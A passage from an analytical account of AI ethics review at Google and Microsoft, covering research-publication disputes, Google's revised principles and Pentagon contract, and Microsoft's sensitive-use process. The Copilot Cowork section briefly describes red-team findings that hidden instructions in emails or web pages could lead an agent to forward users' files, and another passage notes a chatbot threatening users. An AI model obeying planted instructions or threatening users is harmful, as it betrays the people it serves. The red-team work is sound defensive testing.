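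The best-documented case is Google's review of Imagen and Parti, two models that make pictures from written descriptions. Reviewers worried about deepfakes, pornography and images of violence, so Google at first stopped the models from generating people, even in internal tests. Employees were disappointed, especially because other companies' models could generate them. Researchers then made 20,000 artificial images of faces and found that existing software could pick out the photorealistic ones. After that, Google allowed pictures of people as long as no face looked real. It still did not release Imagen to the public in 2022, because the model tended to show people with lighter skin and to portray professions in line with Western gender stereotypes.

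By the end of 2023 Google had reversed its 2022 decision. After weighing the risk of deepfakes against the benefits to small businesses and creators, it agreed to offer image generation subject to strict testing, filters and other safeguards. The 2022 decision therefore delayed the product, and the delay was quite possibly useful. It is hard to tell how much of the change was due to better safeguards and how much to competitors having already released similar products.

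### What the figures leave out

Google published more figures on how many reviews it carried out than on their results. It completed over 100 reviews in the first six months. Most projects fitted the principles, a few had to wait, and reviewers modified some others. One of the modified projects was research on visual speech recognition, or automated lip-reading. To reduce the potential for misuse, Google spelled out the model's limitations and its benefits for people who need assistance.

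Google's 2021 update gave more figures on staff than on review decisions. More than 19,000 employees had taken training on the principles, and its main responsible AI research team was growing to 200 people. A year later Google reported "hundreds" of reviews by the central team, and said that most ended in approval for launch if the project team applied the reviewers' suggestions. In 2023 it reported more than 500 reviews, more than double the year before.

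These numbers are hard to reconcile. If the 2023 total was only a little over 500, the 2022 total was about 250 at most. But in its 2022 post, Google mentioned "thousands" of reviews since 2019. One figure may include informal consultations or the work of separate committees that the other leaves out.

More importantly, Google did not say what share of reviews ended in non-approval, or in the other two possible outcomes, approval and approval with conditions. It also did not say how often the executive council overruled the reviewers, or whether anyone checked that teams had met their conditions. A low refusal rate would not prove that the reviews were weak, since a good reviewer might fix most projects early. But the conditions varied a great deal. Excluding images of people from an image generator is a serious restriction. For datasets and models, the usual condition was a data card or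 model card, a public document describing the dataset or model. The number of reviews that led to one of these rose by 68% in a year. Such documents are useful, especially to other researchers, but a company can publish one without changing the product.

### The "sensitive topics" review

Google also reviewed the papers its researchers wanted to publish. The standard review looked for problems such as the disclosure of trade secrets. In 2020 the company also began requiring researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before they took up any of dozens of subjects, including China, the oil industry, religion, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services. *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), a Reuters story in Insurance Journal, described this requirement from internal documents and interviews.

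Reuters found at least three papers in which reviewers had asked for more favourable treatment of Google's technology. A senior manager told researchers writing about recommendation systems, the software that picks what people see next on services such as YouTube, to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they need not hide the real challenges. Their draft had raised concerns about disinformation, discrimination and political polarisation, but the published version said the systems could promote accurate information and fairness. The researchers also removed every reference to Google products. In a second paper, researchers softened a remark about Google Translate's mistakes.

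The third paper showed that language models can leak personal data and copyrighted text from their training data, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. One of its authors, Nicholas Carlini, complained to hundreds of colleagues in February 2021 about "deeply insidious" edits by company lawyers. According to BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021), the lawyers had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", and had required the authors to delete the finding about copyrighted content. Google denied trying to control the tone and said the authors had used some legal terms inaccurately.

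Google's explanation is reasonable for some of the edits. An employee who loosely describes a privacy problem as a "breach" could create legal trouble for the company without improving the science. Legal precision seems a much weaker reason for replacing "dangers". Unlike project reviews, which were supposed to protect the public from Google's technology, this review also protected Google from its researchers' conclusions. Staff who studied the harms of AI were particularly likely to be affected by it.

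### The paper on large language models

The most famous dispute concerned a paper that Gebru wrote with the linguist Emily Bender and others. The paper, published in March 2021, warned about the race to build ever larger language models. This research was central to Google's business, and its search engine already relied on a language model called BERT.

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) began with the environmental harm of large language models. They cited an estimate that one method of training a language model had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. They argued that such models mainly benefited people who were already well off, while climate change affected poor communities first.

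Their second argument was that text from the internet is plentiful but not representative. OpenAI's GPT-2, for example, learned from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and about two-thirds of Reddit's American users were men. Filtering can make this worse, because a filter that removes pages containing sexual words also removes some that gay and transgender people wrote for each other. Bender and colleagues said developers were building up "documentation debt", with datasets too large to describe after the fact. They recommended collecting only as much data as a project could document.

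They also thought the field was putting its effort in the wrong place. In their view, a language model learns which words tend to go together without any access to what the words mean, so high scores on tests of understanding might not be progress towards understanding. Readers naturally assume that fluent text has a meaning behind it, which makes the models useful for deception. Later models have made the claim about understanding much harder to defend, while the arguments about data and deception have held up better. None of these claims was outlandish for an ethics researcher to make in 2020.

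### Two accounts of Gebru's departure

Both sides described what happened in emails that Platformer, a technology newsletter, published in full. In *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy teams about the paper before writing it, and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comments. In November 2020 she was called to a meeting at a few hours' notice. Her manager's manager told her to retract the paper by 27 November. When she asked why, she learned that her manager could read her the feedback from a confidential document, but she couldn't know who had written it. She wrote a detailed reply and, by her account, got no answer except another order to retract.

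Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, told staff that the paper was submitted for review only a day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks. A team from several departments then found that it did not meet the company's standard for publication. According to Dean, the paper ignored research on more efficient models and ways of reducing bias.

Both accounts of the timing may be true, since Gebru could have warned the policy team months earlier and still submitted the finished draft late. The scholarly objection is more doubtful. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) found that the draft had 128 references and mentioned work on efficiency and bias, while arguing that this work had not gone far enough. Another Google researcher, Nicolas Le Roux, said that internal reviewers had checked his papers for sensitive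 material but never for the quality of the literature review. Dean later said that the paper's environmental figures were wrong by a factor of nearly 100. Gebru answered that many other institutions had cited the same research. Even if Dean was right, a reviewer would normally ask for a correction, and the conference had its own expert reviewers to catch such errors.

The sides also disagree about whether Gebru resigned. She had asked managers to meet a list of conditions, including naming everyone they had consulted. Dean wrote that she had offered to leave on an agreed date if Google refused, and that Google accepted her resignation. Gebru said that Google fired her. She had asked to discuss a last day after her holiday, and Google cut off her email before she got back. The company also reportedly objected to a message in which she told colleagues to stop writing diversity documents because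 nobody was accountable for the results. In both accounts, she threatened to leave and Google ended her employment sooner than she had proposed.

MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that by 15 December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 outsiders had signed a petition supporting her. Reuters could not establish whether the paper had gone through the "sensitive topics" review. Either way, managers could refuse a paper outright for reasons the author was not allowed to examine, a power that Google's ethics reviewers rarely seem to have used on a product.

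### Mitchell's dismissal and the changes that followed

Margaret Mitchell, who had started the ethical AI team and led it with Gebru, publicly criticised Google's treatment of Gebru. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), it accused her of several violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including removing confidential documents and other employees' private data. According to The Business Standard's *Google fires second AI ethics leader as dispute over research, diversity grows*, Google said it had followed the recommendations of investigators and a review committee. Mitchell said she had acted to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing. This explains her motive but doesn't contradict Google's claim that she moved the files. Whether the dismissal was fair depends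 on what the files were, which outsiders cannot judge.

Mitchell also co-wrote the language model paper. It appeared with her name changed to "Shmargaret Shmitchell", and her lawyer said Google had ordered her name removed. Samy Bengio, the manager who had overseen the team, resigned too in April (Grant, Eidelson and Bass, 2021). By then the paper that managers had tried to stop was public and far better known than it would otherwise have been, and Google had lost both leaders of its ethical AI team.

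At a staff meeting in February 2021, Dean admitted that the "sensitive topics" review "is and was confusing" and said that a research director, Zoubin Ghahramani, would clarify the rules. Managers were testing a questionnaire to identify risky projects early, and expected most papers to need no extra vetting. Google also put its responsible AI teams under one executive, Marian Croak, which Grant and Bass (2021) described as an attempt to stabilise them. In its 2021 update, the company wrote that after "a prominent researcher left", it had made research reviews more consistent and transparent and had assigned personnel specialists to sensitive departures.

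Google's researchers continued to publish on responsible AI, including a 2021 paper on the environmental impact of large models. Clearer rules would have solved only part of Gebru's problem, because none of the changes Google described gave an author the right to appeal to someone outside the management that had rejected the paper.

### Moving the reviewers

In 2022 Google expanded its Responsible Innovation team and moved it into the company's compliance office, calling this a sign of "growing maturity". The following year it brought more of its AI reviews into its general system for managing business risks. This gave reviewers access to established procedures when new laws were coming and the number of AI products was rising quickly. It may also have encouraged them to treat ethics as compliance and approve any project that broke no rule.

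Early in 2024 the press reported that Google was reorganising its Responsible Innovation team again. In a note to staff that April, *Building for our AI future*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, did not name the team, but he wrote that Google had recently moved some of its responsibility teams into Trust and Safety, a central department where it was investing more in AI testing. The responsible AI teams in the research division would move to Google DeepMind, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Pichai said the changes would make it clearer who was responsible for what.

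A specialist who works beside the engineers hears about problems earlier than a committee does and can help fix them. Testing also produces evidence about how a model behaves, which a discussion of principles cannot. But a reviewer inside the laboratory may end up reporting to the people who want to launch the model. A testing team is also better placed to judge whether a product works safely than whether Google should sell it, which was the question in the facial recognition and credit-scoring cases. Pichai presented the reorganisation as a way to simplify decisions and move faster.

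He ended the note by warning that Google was a business and not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". That warning seems to cover much of what the Maven protesters did in 2018.

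## Google's rewritten principles and its 2026 Pentagon contract

On 4 February 2025, ten months after Pichai's note, Google replaced its 2018 AI principles with a shorter set that no longer listed applications it would refuse to build. That list was the main promise the Maven protesters had won. Bloomberg Law's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025) reported the deletion the same day, using screenshots of the old page. In April 2026 Google signed a contract that reportedly lets the Pentagon use its AI in classified work for "any lawful government purpose". Google's reviewers could still object to a particular military project, and they seem to have stopped at least one, but they had less in the principles to cite and less to review under the new contract.

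### The old and new principles

Google's current *AI Principles* has eleven short commitments under three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. The 2018 version set out seven aims and four exclusions.

| 2018 | Since February 2025 |
|---|---|
| Proceed where likely benefits substantially exceed foreseeable risks | Almost unchanged |
| Avoid unfair bias, particularly over race, gender, income and other listed traits | "Avoid unfair bias", without the list |
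| Build and test for safety, and monitor some systems after release | Similar, in general terms |
| Offer feedback, explanations and appeal; keep AI under "appropriate human direction and control" | "Appropriate human oversight" and feedback; no mention of explanations or appeal |
| Give opportunity for notice and consent over data | Promote privacy and security; respect intellectual property |
| Uphold scientific standards | Similar, under "bold innovation" |
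| Limit harmful uses, considering purpose, uniqueness, scale and Google's role | No equivalent |
| No technology likely to cause overall harm, unless benefits substantially outweigh risks | No exclusion; the general test of benefits and risks applies |
| No weapons or other technology mainly meant to injure people | No equivalent |
| No surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms | No equivalent |
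| No technology whose purpose breaks widely accepted principles of international law and human rights | Oversight and due diligence should "align with" those principles |

Many of the changes to the seven aims look like shortening, and reviewers could probably reach the same decisions with either text. Google used to promise that people would direct and control its AI, and it now promises that they will oversee it. This small change may matter more for agents, because a person can oversee a system without being able to stop it, though Google may not have intended a difference.

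The loss of the exclusions is more serious. In 2018, only the first of the four allowed a project's benefits to be weighed against its risks. If a reviewer showed that a project was a weapon under the second, it was ruled out. A reviewer now has to argue that the project would do more harm than good, against colleagues who can cite national defence as the benefit.

The 2018 principles did not ban all military work. Google said at the time that it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Perrigo (2025) reports in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, an interview for TIME, that by April 2025 Google was selling services that included DeepMind's AI to the American and Israeli militaries. The revision widened what Google could agree to do for the military customers it already had.

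Google's *Responsible AI*, the blog post that announced the change, gave three reasons for it. AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology that billions of people use. Bodies such as the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization had published common frameworks for companies to follow. Google also believed that democracies should lead in the global competition over AI, and that companies sharing their values should help create AI that "supports national security".

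Only the third reason really bears on weapons. The spread of AI makes it harder for a supplier to know what each customer is doing, but Google could still have declined to build weapons itself. The common frameworks don't obviously replace the deleted promises either, since Google pointed to none that limits autonomous weapons. The post mentions neither weapons nor surveillance, so a reader who did not know the old text would not learn that Google had dropped anything. Google said it would still respect international law and consider whether a job needed custom research or just widely available, general-purpose technology. This distinction mattered in 2026 because the Pentagon wanted a general-purpose model.

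Hassabis, who co-wrote the post, said that month that "our values and our intent has not changed", according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). In April he told Perrigo that "nothing's changed about our principles", because the fundamental test had always been whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm. He also said that the world had become more dangerous, nobody could take the victory of democratic values for granted, and freely available models had turned much of the technology into a commodity. Google's custom work would concentrate on areas such as cyber defence and biosecurity, where he thought the company had a moral duty to help.

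Hassabis is right that both versions include the test of benefits and risks. But Turner points out that the version Hassabis himself announced left out the bans on weapons and surveillance, so something did change. It would be more defensible to say that Google's values stayed the same while its view of the world changed, which Hassabis also partly argued. But a company makes a rule like the weapons clause largely to bind itself when circumstances, or its own opinions, change.

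In 2018, Turner notes, DeepMind pledged not to participate in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack. Hassabis and Jeff Dean also signed. The pledge was separate from Google's principles, so revising the principles did not cancel it, but it seems to have had no means of enforcement beyond the signatories' reputations.

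### Anthropic refuses and OpenAI signs

According to The Standard's *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon The Information reports*, the Pentagon signed agreements in 2025 worth up to $200 million each with several AI companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. On 9 January 2026 it gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept broader terms that allowed any lawful use.

Anthropic's existing contract prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In late February the Pentagon told the company to remove these restrictions by the end of the week or be designated a "supply chain risk". Anthropic refused. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, then designated it a risk and ordered a six-month phase-out of Claude from Pentagon networks, according to Claw Times. He initially said that military contractors must stop using Claude even for non-military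 work, which threatened Anthropic's sales to large companies, but he later withdrew that demand.

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. The Justice Department responded by calling the company an "unacceptable national security risk". A judge later described the designation as illegal retaliation for protected speech. Microsoft filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Google did not file one, although Dean and some of his colleagues signed a supporting brief as individuals.

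Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon concerned two uses that the Pentagon insisted on keeping open, not whether Anthropic would help armed forces fight at all. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* notes that Project Maven, which the software company Palantir now sells, has helped select targets in the Iran conflict with support from Claude.

OpenAI announced its own deal on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. It said the contract protected the same red lines, but Turner writes that some analysts found wide loopholes in the language. OpenAI also said it had kept full control of its "safety stack", the filters and other safeguards around its models. That could matter more than the wording, because a filter under OpenAI's control might block a request that a loosely written contract did not forbid. But the filter would first have to recognise the request, and an analysis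 of phone records can look much the same whether it serves a criminal investigation or mass surveillance.

### What Google reportedly agreed to

The public knows the wording of Google's contract only through press reports. The Information described its terms on 28 April 2026, citing one person familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report, according to The Standard. Google confirmed that a deal exists. A spokesperson called it an extension of an agreement from November, The Decoder reported.

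The contract reportedly allows the Pentagon to use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". Under its terms, the AI system "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". Google has no right under the contract "to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making", and must help the government adjust the models' safety filters when asked.

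Lawyers doubt that the sentence on surveillance and weapons restricts anyone. If the contract said that the Pentagon "shall not" use Gemini, Google's family of AI models, for domestic mass surveillance, doing so would breach the contract and Google could seek a remedy, such as ending the agreement. "Is not intended for" describes a purpose without forbidding anything. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, said that the phrase "is not intended for, and should not be used for" signals that such a use would be unwelcome, but the Pentagon could go ahead without breaking the contract.

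Suppose an intelligence unit wanted Gemini to search the phone and travel records of a million Americans and rank them by hostility to the government. If Google found out and objected that it had never intended its model for this, the Pentagon could reply that its lawyers considered the search lawful, that the contract covered every lawful purpose, and that Google had agreed it had no veto. Google would need another clause to support its objection. If Gemini's filters blocked the request, the unit could ask Google to loosen them.

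The phrase "appropriate human oversight" is also vague. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, said it does not necessarily require a person to intervene between identifying a target and giving the order to fire. An officer's approval of the general mission that morning might be enough. The sentence covers only "domestic" surveillance, so it does not protect people in other countries.

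Bullock and Toh commented on extracts, so another clause might give Google more protection. A non-binding sentence can also help a company object in public or ask for better terms at renewal. Semafor's *Google staff protest AI-Pentagon deal* (2026) cites a report in The Information that Google had included conditions similar to Anthropic's in its proposed deal. If so, either the Pentagon weakened them in negotiation or Google's version was never as firm as Anthropic's.

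The duty to adjust filters affects the running system as well as the paperwork. Some adjustments are justified, since an army bomb-disposal team needs answers about explosives that a public chatbot should refuse to give. But under the reported terms, Google has to help change the filters when the customer asks, whereas OpenAI says it kept control of its own safeguards.

Google might not be able to see what its models are doing either. Managers reassured staff that the Pentagon would have only "API access", meaning that the Pentagon's software would send requests to Gemini through an interface. An ordinary customer's requests go to Google's computers, where Google can check them and cut the customer off. Turner guesses that the military instead runs Gemini on its own isolated servers, since classified networks can't normally connect to a commercial cloud. Google's *Our AI Principles*, the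 web version of the revised text, lists "post-launch monitoring" as part of the company's governance process. If Turner is right, Google couldn't monitor this deployment or switch it off from outside.

A contract like this also changes the job of Google's reviewers. Turner acknowledges that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently because of an ethics review. That resembles the facial recognition and credit-scoring decisions, in which reviewers could ask what a particular product was for. A contract for "any lawful government purpose" gives them no particular product to assess, and the Pentagon is unlikely to send each classified use of Gemini to Google for approval. Google can therefore refuse to build drone software and still supply a model that helps somebody else build it.

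Google denies that it has given up its standards. The spokesperson said that the company remained committed to the principle that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon* (2026). Miller's *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (2026) reports that Kent Walker, by now Google's president of global affairs, also defended the contract after employees protested. At a staff meeting in January, Hassabis had said that he was comfortable with the balance Google was striking. A senior policy manager had also described a thorough process for checking military uses against the new principles, though that process can only check the uses Google knows about.

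### Should a supplier limit lawful government use?

The Pentagon's position rests on a serious argument about accountability. Voters can remove a government, courts can stop it and Congress can cut off its money, but the public can do none of this to the head of an AI company. If Anthropic or Google could forbid lawful operations, a few executives would be making the country's defence policy. Commanders also couldn't be sure that their software would keep working, and they would struggle to replace it during a war. Hassabis makes the related point that democratic values may lose unless companies work with democratic governments.

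The argument for limits is that "lawful" restrains a government less than it seems to. Legislators wrote most surveillance law before machines could read and compare millions of people's records, so an agency may now be able to lawfully carry out surveillance that once would have required more analysts than it could find. The government is also the first to judge whether its own operations are lawful. The Pentagon's argument depends on courts and legislators, but they may learn of a secret operation too late or never. Turner gives the example of the American strikes off the coast of Venezuela, which had killed more than 150 people by late February 2026 and which the Pentagon considered legal.

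Suppliers may also know things their customer does not, such as how often a model's identifications are wrong. A company that declines to sell its product for one purpose does not take over defence policy, because the government can buy from a competitor, as it did.

Separating limits agreed in advance from a power to interfere in operations would resolve much of the disagreement. A supplier that could shut down a model halfway through a rescue because it disliked the mission would be dangerous. A written limit that both sides accept before the sale doesn't create this problem, because the military can plan for it. Google's contract reportedly rules out a veto over operations, which seems reasonable, but that is no reason to omit binding limits. The Pentagon was entitled to stop buying from Anthropic, but this hardly justified threatening the company's business with everyone else.

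Written limits depend heavily on the customer's honesty if the supplier can't check whether the customer has kept to them. Turner notes that even Anthropic's chief executive did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran.

### The staff who objected

In an open letter to Pichai, Google employees argued that the company could not know how the Pentagon used its technology in classified work, and that the only sure way to avoid serious harm was to refuse all such work. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* reported more than 560 signatures when employees published the letter, hours before news of the deal, and other reports put the number above 600. Many signatories worked at Google DeepMind. Earlier in the year, more than 900 Google employees had called on the company to support Anthropic's red lines.

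Turner signed the letter, although he thought refusing all classified work was the wrong place to draw the line. He had spent months trying to stop the deal from inside the company, so he is describing a campaign he took part in and lost. His account is most reliable on what he wrote and whom he sent it to. He mostly had to guess what senior managers said to one another.

In late February he organised a petition asking Dean to oppose the deal, and about 250 people in DeepMind and Google's research division signed it. In March he persuaded Dean to sign the brief in support of Anthropic. The New York Times then reported that some officials were reluctant to rely on Google, partly because employees had signed the brief and partly because the 2018 Maven protest had led Google to drop a contract. That protest may therefore still have been reducing the Pentagon's trust in Google eight years later,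 though not by enough to prevent a deal.

Turner's 25-page counterproposal would have ruled out untargeted profiling of people and autonomous targeting without human control, while allowing uses such as missile defence. Google's chief scientist would have appointed a seven-member body to advise on contracts, with two seats for Google Cloud. The body could have delayed a deal for at most ten days.

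These powers are modest, but Turner had thought about how earlier safeguards at Google disappeared. If Google's leaders overrode the body, that would appear in a yearly report to all the company's AI staff. If they wanted to dissolve it, they would have to give notice and disclose any unresolved breaches it had found. The proposal would have made it harder for a chief executive to act quietly, though it couldn't have stopped a determined one. According to Turner, experts in military and surveillance law praised the draft.

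Nobody at Google told Turner that the proposal had been rejected. Over lunch on 17 March, he suggested that Dean lead the new body, but Dean did not take up the idea. On 1 April Turner messaged Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. They did not reply at first. After a reminder, one of them sent him to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but said that an answer would take months. Turner went back to the senior staff, warned them that the Pentagon's deadline was in July and offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions, but heard nothing more. He learned from a group chat at 11:45 one night that Google had signed, and says that the company never announced the deal internally.

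Turner acknowledges that there may have been a legitimate complication he did not know about. Google's own lawyers may also have been working on better terms, and the company had no obligation to use a research scientist's draft in its negotiations with the Pentagon. Still, Hassabis had asked for an evaluation, and the senior staff never told Turner what they thought of the proposal. If they had rejected it, someone would have had to give a reason that employees could dispute.

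Some of Turner's conclusions go further than his evidence. He argues that a threat by Dean to resign would have won at least some binding terms, and infers that Dean never made one. But Pichai might have let Dean go, or the Pentagon might have refused to give way. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms and that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, would have supplied its models anyway. He hoped that Google would walk away and that an early show of independence might bring OpenAI and Anthropic into a coalition. That is possible, though Anthropic's treatment gave the other companies a strong reason not to try.

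Turner's argument about the 2018 pledge is stronger. A signatory could argue that selling a general-purpose model does not count as supporting autonomous weapons, especially when the contract says the model isn't intended for them. Turner replies that Google is supplying its best AI to a military that wants such weapons, after giving up the right to object. He thinks signatories should explain how their position fits the pledge, say openly that they no longer hold it, or leave. An explanation would at least let outsiders judge the argument.

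Turner left Google DeepMind on 9 June. René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android software, also resigned over the contract, saying management had lost its moral compass. By August several employees had said publicly that they quit because of the contract, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

Dean left that month too. Turner wrote that the departure honoured the pledge, but noted that nothing public connected it with the Pentagon. Axios reported that Dean left with several colleagues to start a company in which Google will invest. This gives some reason to doubt a connection, since companies do not often fund people who leave in protest against them.

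### The responsibility team leaves DeepMind

Google reorganised its AI safety staff again soon after these departures. According to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026), it planned to move a team of about 90 people who worked on AI responsibility from DeepMind to its global affairs division in early September 2026. Global affairs handles lobbying and public policy. The team tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied how chatbots affect users. The Wall Street Journal first reported the plan after seeing an internal email and message board discussions.

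Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, a summary of the Journal's report, says that some team members feared for the independence of their research. They also worried about losing access to the people developing Gemini, which would make it harder to know what questions to ask. Several asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, and Google refused. The company said that many teams across Google worked on safety, and that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would strengthen "their ability to inform safety for our models and products".

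This is hard to reconcile with the 2024 reorganisation, in which Pichai moved responsible AI teams into DeepMind to bring them closer to the models. Google may have had good reasons to change its mind, and a team outside the laboratory no longer answers to managers who want to launch the next model on time. But a division that lobbies governments and defends the company in public has its own interests, much like the policy and public relations staff who took part in the "sensitive topics" reviews. A finding that Gemini could help someone make a chemical weapon, or that it harms lonely users, would be at least as awkward for the people who represent Google in Washington as for those managers.

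The team's new place in the company may matter less than what it can still do. Testers in any department can find dangers if they get each model weeks before release, with enough access to probe it properly. If they have to ask DeepMind for access and wait, they may not finish testing until after the launch. In its public statement, Google did not say when the team would see new models or whether it could publish its findings.

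## Microsoft's review of sensitive uses

Microsoft requires its teams to report any "sensitive use" of AI to its ethics reviewers, whereas Google long left teams to decide whether to request a review. A sensitive use is Microsoft's term for one whose possible harm triggers extra review. The rule has led Microsoft to restrict products and turn down business. But it did not stop the company's search chatbot from threatening users in 2023, and it apparently played no part in discovering what an Israeli intelligence unit was storing on Microsoft's servers.

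### The committee, the office and the rulebook

Microsoft's programme began with Aether (AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research), the committee it set up in 2017 to review new AI services. Aether advised the company's leaders. In 2019 Microsoft added the Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules and handles reviews of sensitive uses. Natasha Crampton, the chief responsible AI officer, leads the office.

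The office's main rulebook is the Responsible AI Standard. Microsoft wrote a first version in 2019 but decided it was too vague, according to *Ethical AI 2.0*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Microsoft published the second version in June 2022 (Microsoft, 2022). More than 30 researchers, lawyers, designers and engineers wrote it, according to Microsoft's guide to the document.

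Under the 2022 Standard, a team fills in an impact assessment, a questionnaire about its system. If the answers match the definition of a sensitive use, the team must report the system to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI for review and follow any extra requirements that result. The team must also check the system against the definition at least once a year. This is sensible because a new use can bring new risks, for example if border police start using a translation tool built for hotels. According to Microsoft's entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the office also keeps a list of restricted uses, which carry specific limits on development or deployment.

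Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) gives the current tests. A use is sensitive if someone could foresee that using or misusing the system would lead to any of these:

- A consequential effect on a person's legal status or life opportunities, as when a system decides who gets healthcare first.
- Significant physical or psychological injury, for example from a faulty safety alarm in a factory.
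- A restriction of human rights, such as cameras in public spaces that could limit people's freedom to assemble.

Because the tests cover misuse, a team can't escape review by insisting that it built the product for something harmless. The hospital debt agent described earlier would probably meet the first test. But the team fills in its own questionnaire, so the reviewers depend on the team to recognise and admit the problem.

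The Responsible AI Council oversees the programme and meets every quarter. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, leads it with Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer and executive in charge of AI. The other members are corporate vice presidents from engineering, sales and the rest of the business. As on Google's executive council, some of these people stand to gain when a product launches. In its description of the council, Microsoft does not explain how the group would settle a dispute over a single product.

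### One agent, from referral to release

Copilot Cowork is an agent in Microsoft's office software that sends emails, arranges meetings and manages calendars. None of the three tests obviously covers it, but Microsoft wrote that the agent qualified for a sensitive use review because of its "agentic capabilities". The company therefore seems to apply the tests more broadly than their wording suggests.

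The Sensitive Uses team and Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own products to find their weaknesses, identified several risks together. A user might trick Cowork into ignoring its rules, or instructions hidden in a web page or email might cause it to. For instance, an agent that reads a supplier's message could forward the user's files to the supplier. Cowork might also write something harmful or do the task badly.

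The product team then built its own tests for these risks. Microsoft reports that the tests showed "a higher degree of resistance", but the case study includes no scores or baseline for comparison.

Cowork's safeguards are easier to judge. It can access only the data and functions the user already has permission to use. It refuses to rate individual employees' performance, and it warns the user about suspected hidden instructions. It also asks for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original request. That exception could be large, because someone who types "sort out Thursday's meeting with Madrid" may not realise that this could count as permission to send ten emails.

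Microsoft offered Cowork to early-access customers in late March 2026 and to everyone else in June. The case study does not separate the safeguards the reviewers demanded from those the developers had already planned, so it is hard to tell how much the review changed.

The link between risk and design is clearer in the review of Copilot Health, which answers questions using people's medical records and data from their watches. The product team and the Office of Responsible AI worried that users would leave out important details. For example, someone with a sore calf might not mention a recent long-haul flight, which could point to a blood clot. Microsoft designed the product to ask follow-up questions, and more than 250 clinicians helped evaluate it before a limited American release in May 2026.

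The Sensitive Uses team has processed more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, including over 450 between July 2025 and June 2026. More than 30% of these recent submissions involved agents or other autonomous features, and nearly 30% were custom systems for particular customers. In 2024, 77% of the team's cases concerned generative AI, according to DIGIT. A separate process covered nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features in the latest year. In that process, employees answer a few factual questions, and software shows them which requirements apply.

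The Sensitive Uses team now receives almost nine cases a week, which probably explains why it relies on product teams to do much of the testing. Microsoft breaks the cases down by subject but not by result, so its figures, like Google's, show the reviewers' workload but not how often they rejected a proposal.

### Products and sales that changed

Microsoft's withdrawal of emotion recognition is good evidence that the Standard could lead the company to remove existing features. Its face-analysis service used to estimate people's emotions, age and gender from photographs. In June 2022 Microsoft closed these features to new customers and gave existing ones a year to stop using them. New customers also had to apply for access to its facial recognition. This went further than Google's decision in 2020 to hold back new emotion services, because customers were already using the features Microsoft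 removed. Microsoft made the change to bring the service into line with its new Standard, so it resulted more from a general rule than from a single case.

The restrictions on synthetic voices came directly from a sensitive use review, according to a blog post by Microsoft (2022). The technology could copy a voice almost perfectly. AT&T used it to let shoppers talk to Bugs Bunny, and the insurer Progressive used it for Flo, the character in its advertisements, but a fraudster could have used it to impersonate somebody's daughter. After the review, Microsoft limited who could buy the service and defined acceptable uses in advance. It kept selling the technology, but only to customers who explained what the voice was for.

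In the best-known case, Microsoft refused to sell facial recognition to a Californian police agency. Smith described the refusal at Stanford University in April 2019 (The Star, *Microsoft turned down facial-recognition sales on human rights concerns*, 2019). The agency wanted the software in cars and body cameras so officers could scan the face of anyone they stopped. Microsoft concluded that officers would wrongly hold women and minorities for questioning more often, because the software was trained mostly on pictures of white men.

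In the same talk, Smith said that Microsoft had refused to put facial recognition on cameras in the capital of a country that Freedom House, which rates political liberty, does not consider free. But *Microsoft Refused to Sell Facial Recognition Tech to California Law Enforcement* (Weiss, 2019) reports that the company had sold the technology to an American prison, a more contained setting.

Microsoft refused the two projects for different reasons. Better training data would weaken the objection to the police cameras. In the foreign capital, Microsoft feared that the government would suppress public gatherings, and more accurate software would make that easier. A reviewer who considers only bias could approve the second project once the engineers had fixed the error rates.

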